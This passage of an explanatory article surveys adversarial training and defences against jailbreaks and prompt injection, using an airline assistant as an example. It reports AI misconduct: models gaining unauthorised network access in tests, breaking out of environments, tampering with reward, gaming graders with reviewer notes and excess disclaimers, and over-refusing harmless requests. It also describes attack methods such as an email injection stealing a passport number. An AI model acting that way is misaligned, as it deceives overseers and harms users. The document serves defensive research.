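where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose the airline rewards its assistant for satisfied passengers, and 1 percent of replies contain a false promise. Passengers like false promises, so Ā is positive. The behaviour spreads slowly at first, and then faster as π grows. (OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when an update that relied partly on users' approval made ChatGPT sycophantic.) The Beam team found that the formula predicted changes during reinforcement learning better than a behaviour's starting frequency did. An airline could therefore measure both quantities before a long training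 run and correct the reward if a rare, unwanted behaviour was scoring well.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. It breaks the change in a trait's frequency into separate, measurable training pressures, and tests this breakdown on several training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. A trick for one kind of coding problem earns a reward only on that kind, while considering what the grader rewards can help on nearly every problem.

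This complicates the advice to vary the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety helped good behaviour carry over to new situations, and it may help grader-pleasing carry over too. If the grader scores every example correctly, adding more examples can't separate good behaviour from grader-pleasing. Reading the examples won't help either, since all the rewarded replies may be what the developer wanted.

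### What Anthropic changed

Many graders make mistakes, and these mistakes are easier to fix. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment still had an open connection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company next paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models attempt tasks for reward. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect models trying to probe or escape the environments, and took care that training would not reward models for evading the classifier. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed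 closed until people could review them or an improved classifier was ready.

Anthropic had been trying to fix its training environments for months before the July report. In February, it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems, including tasks that models could cheat on or not complete. It returned the flagged environments to use only after repairing them. Some flaws still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

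Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, to see how this would affect its behaviour. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It had behaved far less badly before this training. Yet the trained model appeared well behaved in tests without an obvious grader, so it might have passed an ordinary safety check.

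The experiment shows that rewarding enough cheating can cause severe misbehaviour, but it doesn't establish what caused the July incidents. In a later assessment, which also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic found no single root cause. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation despite strong evidence against this. Such biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common during training, so the training environments probably did not reward it directly. Adding environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

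## How does adversarial training work?

The simulation that Mythos 5 failed recreated an incident that had already happened. Adversarial training aims to find and correct such failures in advance.

The standard statement of the goal comes from image recognition. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote it as a problem within a problem:

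min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for the correct output. The loss L is large when the model's output is bad. The allowed set S(x) contains every version of x that an attacker may use. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the version x′ that produces the greatest loss. E averages the result over many examples. The outer minimisation represents the developer, who looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst versions.

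For the airline, x might be a request for 10 percent back from a passenger without insurance, y a polite refusal, and S(x) every way of making that request. Suppose two assistants make false promises at these (invented) rates:

| How the passenger asks | Share of requests | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Appeals to loyalty | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Says an employee already agreed | 0.1% | 30% | 2% |

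Ordinary training favours A, which makes a false promise in about 0.13 percent of replies, compared with 1 percent for B. The min-max objective favours B, because B's highest rate for any way of asking is 2 percent, while A's is 30 percent. This objective ignores how rarely passengers ask in the third way, which makes sense if some of them are looking for a way of asking that gets them a false promise.

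For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount. Their search works out how the loss depends on each pixel, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. The network then trains on the resulting image. When they ran the search on the same image from 100,000 random starting points, it kept ending at nearly the same loss, so it was probably finding something close to the worst case. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still correctly classified 46 percent of small colour photographs and over 89 percent of handwritten digits. If the loss is small for every image within the limit, no attack within the limit can succeed, but this guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

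### Attack, label, retrain, attack again

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a language model, so developers approximate it with the loop described earlier for the airline's assistant. They attack the model, label its replies, retrain it on the failures and attack again. Each new version needs new attacks because many of the old inputs no longer work. The model learns only from failures that somebody found, so the attackers' skill limits how well the training works.

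Adversarial training is harder for language than for images for two reasons. First, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make has no simple boundary. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels are slightly altered, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and two messages with no words in common can make the same request. Second, text changes a whole token at a time, so an attacker can't gradually increase the model's error through tiny adjustments, as they can with pixels.

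Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that safety training should stop a language model from producing harmful output whatever the prompt, so the set of allowed attacks includes anything anyone could type. They argue that existing methods train thoroughly in a small neighbourhood around each example but have too few examples. As a result, a model can withstand an elaborate attack and still produce harmful output when a request is simply reworded.

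The other difficulty is labelling. Some replies are hard to judge even in ordinary data, and attackers tend to drift towards cases where people disagree. A program can't do the labelling either, because if another model could reliably recognise the failures, developers would use that model in the first place, as Daniel Ziegler observes in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, which is about the experiment described next.

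### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler led an early attempt to reach very high reliability with this loop, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, were concerned with future systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, and used a harmless task as a stand-in. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to any character. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

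The team trained a separate model with 304 million weights, a kind of safety classifier, to score each new sentence. They did not retrain the model that wrote the stories. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one or it reached 100 tries.

The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a prompt and its continuation. Three rounds of attack followed:

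- Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 snippets to the training data.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages. People labelled the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, which added 12,514 snippets.
- Contractors rewrote violent passages with a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 snippets.

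After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time, so that every classifier learned from 166,210 examples and any improvement had to come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

They also made the classifiers very cautious, rejecting any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above roughly 0.2 percent. This blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the story model could write another. Raters comparing filtered and unfiltered stories preferred the filtered version about 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality. Ziegler told AXRP that a strict filter would probably reduce quality more on tasks with fewer acceptable answers than story writing. An airline's assistant, for example, can give only a few correct answers to a question about a refund.

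| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Injurious test snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless test snippets blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, but the tool offset most of that increase. Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, not much longer than the 20 minutes they took to fool the first one without it.

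Adversarial training produced no measurable gain on ordinary text. The classifier trained on the first round of attacks missed three injurious snippets and the others missed two, which is far too few to tell them apart. Without a filter, about 2.4 percent of the test snippets contained an injury. The first classifier reduced that to an estimated 3 in 100,000, and the final one to an estimated 2 in 100,000. So nearly all of the reliability came from ordinary training and the strict threshold.

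Retraining seemed to fix old weaknesses without creating many new ones. The final classifier caught most of the passages written to fool earlier versions, and the passages that fooled it usually also fooled the earlier versions.

### Why the result disappointed its authors

Redwood first announced the project in upbeat terms. It later added a note saying the tone had been too positive, and said it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the AXRP interview. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed.

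After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a jumble of unrelated phrases. The classifier gave this a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury and would have let it through.

The team offered several explanations. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a remark hinting that someone had been hurt the day before. The instructions encouraged this, because contractors had to get the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. The classifier was therefore trained on few blatant injuries in disguise, and its training labels were less certain. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39 percent of the ordinary test snippets, compared with 10.2 percent of the adversarial ones.

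The team also retrained too rarely. They updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same few tricks. The researchers suspect that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks instead of getting better at recognising injuries. More frequent retraining would have made each trick stop working sooner and pushed the contractors to find new ones.

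Finally, the model was small, and it never properly learned the adversarial examples. With an ordinary 50 percent threshold instead of the strict one, it classed more than 99 percent of the tool-assisted passages held back from training as harmless, though most contained an injury. A larger model would probably have done better, and the team didn't think the experiment showed that adversarial training can't work.

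Ziegler wished the team had counted only clear injuries as failures but trained the classifier to reject a wider range of text, which would have left a safety margin. The airline could likewise count only an actual false promise as a failure, but train the assistant to avoid vague hints about refunds too.

### Automated attackers

Frequent retraining is expensive when paid contractors write every attack. Redwood tried to train a language model to write the attacks instead, but the model's examples were repetitive, and many were harmless passages that a classifier had wrongly blocked. More recent attempts to automate the attacks have been more successful.

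In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. The model writes an attack, responds to it, and learns from a reward model's scoring of the exchange, so both roles improve together. The researchers report safety improvements of up to 95 percent on their benchmarks. They also proved that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every input. But a real training run is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium, and "safely" means only that the reward model scores the response as safe.

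In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender, since a model that can write good attacks is itself unsafe. They also object to making the attacker's reward the opposite of the defender's, because the attacker can then earn reward by making the defender produce gibberish, which counts as a bad reply but teaches the defender little.

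One method uses separate attacker and defender models. The attacker rewrites a request and earns a reward if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A judge model first checks that the rewritten request still means the same thing, which serves roughly the same purpose as limiting pixel changes in adversarial training on images. The judge then compares two replies instead of scoring one, because language models are better at choosing between answers than at scoring them consistently. An airline could train its assistant this way, with an attacker that tries to make it give false promises or refuse valid claims.

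To address the shortage of examples, Hu and colleagues started with about 100 harmful replies and generated requests that might lead to each one. They did this with a language model of a different design, which can fill in missing text before a passage as well as after it. They then trained on the 16 most effective requests for each reply, 1,600 in all. The resulting models were considerably more robust than models trained on a fixed set of requests.

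The risk measured on generated requests is provably within 2Mε of the true risk, where M is an upper limit on the loss and ε is an upper limit on the average difference between generated and real requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is only useful if ε is small, and nobody can measure ε for everything that people might type.

### Attacking the model's internal state

Searching for text that makes a model misbehave is slow because text is made of discrete words or word pieces, which can't be changed gradually. Latent adversarial training instead lets the attacker change the model's activations, the numbers it computes between its layers. Activations vary continuously, so the attacker can strengthen the attack by adjusting them in small steps, as with the pixels of an image.

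Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific target. Let f be the earlier layers of the network and g the later ones, and let each request x come with a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. The attacker finds

δ* = the δ no longer than ε that minimises L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

which is the small shift in activations that makes the harmful reply most likely. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce L( g(f(x) + δ*), y ), so that the model gives the harmless reply in spite of the shift. In the jailbreak experiments, the attacker could shift the activations at four layers, but only at positions belonging to the user's request.

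Sheshadri and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights against six kinds of attack. The most effective attack succeeded 48.8 percent of the time against the original model, 14.3 percent after ordinary refusal training and 6.8 percent after latent adversarial training was added. These rates may be too high, because the automated judge counted some failed attacks as successes. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. The researchers could still attack the model successfully by hand, though they found this relatively difficult.

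On an older Llama model, latent adversarial training needed about 9 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while a method that searched for attacks in actual text needed about 6,500 times as much. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight attack steps take about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. They ran the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model and trained far fewer weights, which reduced total computation by about 30 percent but made the model somewhat less robust.

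Working with activations also restores a simple limit on the attacker, who can move them by at most a distance ε. But some activations within this limit may correspond to no possible message, and some real messages may produce activations outside it. A model that resists every change within the limit might therefore still fail on an ordinary message.

One advantage of latent adversarial training is that developers don't need to know which input causes a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to weaken harmful behaviours planted in a model behind a secret trigger, without knowing the trigger. They cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training on text strengthened a planted behaviour instead of removing it.

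### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) dropped the search for attacks in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful reply, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write it. If training disrupts those states, the attacker's choice of prompt shouldn't matter.

Their method compares the activations of the original model, h_old, with those of the model in training, h_new, on two sets of text. On harmful replies, the loss is

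max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training pushes the model's activations away from the direction they used to take, and the model tends to break off or produce nonsense. On ordinary conversations and proper refusals, the loss is the distance between h_old and h_new, which keeps the model's behaviour there as it was.

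Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with adversarial training, using a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one particular attack. That attack succeeded on only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but another succeeded on 68.7 percent. With circuit breakers, no attack on a Mistral model succeeded more than 23.3 percent of the time. The adversarially trained model was also much worse at conversation, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.5 for the model with circuit breakers and 7.6 for the original. For a Llama 3 model, circuit breakers lowered the average success rate across nine attacks and a test with no attack from 38.1 to 3.8 percent.

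Zou and colleagues say that the method suits content a model should never produce, and that they concentrated on single exchanges rather than long conversations. This makes it a poor fit for the airline. "You will receive a $200 certificate" is correct for one passenger and a false promise to another, so a circuit breaker that stopped the assistant from writing it would also block valid offers. (Nor do good results on known attacks settle how a defence fares against adaptive attacks, which people design with that defence in view.)

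### The price in refusals

Making a model more resistant to attacks can also make it refuse more harmless requests. Even circuit breakers raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from real conversations, from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama 3 and from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral.

A much larger increase appears in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, by Gupta, Shah and Zhang (May 2026). They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from an existing collection and had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights answer each one 64 times. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the 2,388 requests that had received both harmful and safe answers, so that each came with a safe answer in the model's own words. They then fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half of these requests or a random half.

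In a second pair of experiments, the researchers alternated the same requests with an equal number of harmless ones that had the same elaborate framing as an attack. The table shows the results on new requests.

| Training examples | Attacks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
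| Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest attacks and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on about 1,200 attack examples was enough to make the model refuse most harmless requests that looked like attacks. A smaller Llama model, with 3 billion weights, changed even more. Its attack success rate fell from 20.1 percent to about 1 percent, but its refusal rate for harmless lookalikes rose from 14–22 percent to 90–94 percent, depending on the test. Fine-tuning on the same number of plain harmless requests had a far smaller effect, so the attack examples were responsible. Those examples were consistent with the intended rule, but also with a cruder rule of refusing anything framed like an attack.

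Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common real attacks are. Suppose 1,000 people send the larger model elaborately framed requests, and 10 of them want something harmful. Training on the hardest attacks would prevent about one harmful answer, but the model would turn away about 600 more people with legitimate requests. That might be acceptable if the harmful answer could lead to deaths, but not if it would cost an airline $200.

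Adding lookalikes recovered a good part of the loss, though even the best result in the table is worse than the original model's. With lookalikes included, training on the hardest attacks gave better protection, while training on a random selection left the model more willing to answer lookalikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a broader range of attacks teaches the model finer distinctions.

Estimates of over-refusal also depend heavily on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama 3 model still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) used a different set of requests and found that a Llama 3 model of the same size with latent adversarial training refused 28.5 percent of them. On that set, the refusal rate was 16.5 percent with circuit breakers and 39.5 percent with plain refusal training. So adversarial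 methods don't always cause more needless refusals than simpler ones.

In the airline example, the lookalikes (legitimate requests that resemble attacks) would come from eligible passengers who argue. Adding them to the training set might not be enough for a small model, because telling lookalikes from attacks probably takes some ability as well as the right data. Even with lookalikes in its training data, the smaller of the two Llama models still refused more than half of them.

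## Does adversarial training hold up against attackers who adapt?

There is good evidence that adversarial training blocks attacks like those in the training data. It often makes new attacks harder to find, though how much harder varies a great deal. Nobody has shown that it completely removes a failure from a language model.

### Old attacks and new ones

Google's work on Gemini shows that the success of adversarial training depends heavily on whether the attacks are old or new. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore prompt injections. In a typical test, a user asks the model to summarise recent emails, one of which contains instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker.

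Automated attackers produced many thousands of successful injections. To get good replies for training, the team added a warning about private data to the prompt and kept the replies in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then fine-tuned the model on these replies and also trained it with reinforcement learning.

The team first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections that attackers had developed against Gemini 2.0. These injections succeeded 92 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. The team then had three automated attackers develop new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows how often each attacker's best injection extracted the passport number.

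| Tool that the attacker tried to misuse | Attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data) | A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training data) | A | 100% | 94.6% |
| | B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | C | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. But someone who wants a passport number will choose attacker A, which still succeeded almost every time against the calendar tool. It reached that rate after about 2,160 queries to the model, half as many as it had used on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the benefit of the training, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

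In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt reduced successful attacks far more than the training did. With the warning, Attacker A's success rate was 10.8 percent against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent against Gemini 2.5. But the warning could block legitimate requests, because it tells the model not to reveal private information, and a passenger might want an assistant to send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also think it may work less well against more complicated attacks.

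OpenAI uses a similar loop to protect the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained with reinforcement learning. According to ITPro, the company continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A later result fits that forecast. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to rank conflicting instructions, which made paid testers succeed less often but didn't stop them.

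### How the costs grow

FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how adversarial training affects the effort an attacker needs. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, July 2024) reported that larger models benefited more from adversarial training, but that greater size did little to protect models without it. A small model with adversarial training resisted attacks better than a large one without it.

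*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), the fuller version of the study, covered models with up to about 14 billion weights. Most did simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam. In each round of training, the researchers added 200 new attacks on the current model. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent in five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5 percent.

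Attackers could still raise their success rate by spending more computation, and the rate climbed smoothly, with no sign of a point beyond which extra effort was useless. For the spam task, the researchers worked out how much computation an attacker needed for a 2 percent success rate. The relationship was roughly

A = c · Dˢ, with s below 1

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the developer's computation on adversarial training, and c and s depend on the model. If s were 0.5 (an invented value), a developer who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. For every model size in the study, an attacker who matched each increase in the developer's spending would gain ground. Larger models put the developer in a better position, though, and Howe and colleagues suggest that for large enough models, attacking could eventually cost more than defending.

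The formula compares how fast the developer's and the attacker's resource use grows, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that an attack takes few resources. The developer trains a model once, while the attacker in this study had to spend resources again on every message. In Redwood's experiment, the time people needed to carry out an attack doubled.

The protection also depended on how closely a new attack resembled the ones used in training. The larger models kept most of their protection when the researchers changed the attack slightly, but no model reliably did when they changed it more. An airline that trained its assistant against passengers who appeal to loyalty might therefore make that tactic much less successful but barely affect a very different one.

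### Attackers with few limits

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The defences included carefully written prompts, adversarial training and separate detectors. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. The new attacks succeeded on every request against circuit breakers, which had done very well in their developers' tests.

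The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants together broke every defence, while an automated attack succeeded in 69 percent of cases.

These results are strong evidence against any claim that a defence has eliminated a failure. They are weaker evidence of how hard each defence is to break, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether it could be broken at all and deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. A defence that a well-funded team can overcome in a few days may still stop a casual attacker.

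The adversarially trained models in the study had also been trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only training that generates new attacks against the current model has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it used. A developer who repeatedly generates new attacks and retrains the model might build a stronger defence than the 12 in the study, but the model would still be exposed to kinds of attack that were never generated in training.

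### Why a newer model was easier to break

Companies combine several kinds of safety training in their models and often keep the details secret, so outsiders can test only the combined result. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Five models from different companies graded the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four classified the reply as harmful.

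Well-known disguises hardly worked any more. They succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Claude Fable 5, with about 47,000 attempts against each model. Franco didn't test them on the newer Fable 5.1.

All three models faced two other families of attack. Iterative attacks use the model's replies to improve the next attempt, while one-shot attacks get only one attempt. Each model faced every request once under each family, and the success rates below are shares of those runs.

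| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both families | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative attacks | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot attacks | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Iterative attacks, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot attacks, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Attacks succeeded most often overall against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. For iterative attacks, much of the difference between it and Fable 5 arose because Fable 5 returned nothing to 44 percent of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among attempts that drew a reply, the three models had fairly similar rates. Not replying still prevents harm, but Franco tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether Fable 5 also left more legitimate ones unanswered.

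One-shot attacks, however, succeeded about 14 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, even among attempts that drew a reply. Franco concludes that the newer model had become worse at resisting them.

That is probably right, but the size of the drop is doubtful, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of one-shot and iterative attacks about equally. This isn't obvious, because a one-shot attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, while an iterative attacker can recover from a poor start. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

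The ranking also depended on how many judges had to agree. Fable 5 was the safest of the three whatever the number, but Opus 4.8 was the least safe when only one or two judges had to agree, and Fable 5.1 was the least safe when more had to.

The models also failed on different subjects. Attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.24 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 1 percent or less against the two Fable models. Fable 5 was the weakest on misinformation. Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies to 45.6 percent of attempts involving psychological manipulation, but iterative attacks on child safety succeeded about half as often against it as against Fable 5. A new version can therefore fix one weakness while another gets worse, so test results for these three models can't be carried over to their successors. An airline would need to repeat its tests whenever its supplier updated the model.

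### Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

Franco's figures leave out the filters that companies put around their models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two safety classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers began with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

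Claude used the list to write many requests and replies of each kind. The developers added translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. To limit over-refusal, they also trained both on harmless queries from a contractor. The research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) points out that developers can update the constitution to cover new threats and generate new training data from it, without retraining the assistant.

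Of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86 percent succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4 percent succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and increased computing costs by 23.7 percent.

Because both the training data and the test attacks were synthetic, Anthropic also held a public contest. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. The contest made things easier for attackers because an automatic grader showed them how well they were doing and Anthropic left the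 classifiers unchanged throughout.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found more weaknesses in the design. Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, and some replies look harmless without the request. Attacks that exploited this also reduced the quality of the model's answers, and two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. To fix this weakness, the team built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50 percent more to run.

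To save money, they split the screening into two stages. A cheap classifier checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the activations the assistant has already computed:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

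Here a is the list of activations at the current token, and training sets the numbers w and b. The system averages the result over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, where the final score combines both classifiers' results.

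The team paid people to attack each design and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
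| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running the model. The saving is the clearest result here. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts across the three newer designs, less than half the rate for the old one. But these numbers are too small to rank the newer designs. Even if the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage version without a probe, testers would have found no more than one vulnerability in it nearly half the time.

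Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals of ordinary requests, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent for the final system. The drop is only about a third when the final system is compared with the team's own version of the old design, which refused 0.073 percent in the newer study.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours of testing. Paid testers didn't find one for the two-stage version without a probe either, but experts outside the programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final system may well have a universal jailbreak too.

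### Harden the model or screen it?

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, compares the costs of the two approaches. Fine-tuning a model to resist attacks is expensive at the start, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model, but it adds little to the cost of each reply. A filter needs no change to the model but usually adds to the cost of every query. The linear probe adds almost nothing to that cost, though it has to be trained on the activations of the model it protects.

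Screening also lets a company update the classifier quickly when it discovers a new attack, and adjust the threshold without changing how the assistant writes. But a classifier is little use on an open-weight model, because users can run the model without it. And if the airline's assistant often made false promises, a good classifier would leave many passengers without an answer by blocking them.

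Detectors can fail as badly as trained models. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, and their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent of the time against the fourth. Their automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which makes it much easier to search for an attack that works, and most of the detectors were small. Anthropic's classifiers have held up better, perhaps because they use larger models and cover a narrow subject, but the two sets of tests differ too much to be sure.

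Using both methods makes sense if they fail on different inputs. The chance that a harmful reply gets through is

P(model fails) × P(classifier misses it, given that the model failed)

If 10 percent of attacks succeed against the model and the classifier misses 5 percent of the resulting replies, 0.5 percent of attacks get past both. But an attacker who adapts will look for inputs that defeat both, which raises the classifier's miss rate. Defences that work in different ways make such inputs rarer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

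Screening has the stronger evidence for weapons questions, where one detailed answer could do great harm and few legitimate users need one. The airline should begin with the model, because most of its passengers want a correct answer about refunds, which a blocked reply doesn't give them. A classifier could then check each draft against the policy and the booking, and have the assistant redo any draft that promises too much.

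### Changing how a model fails

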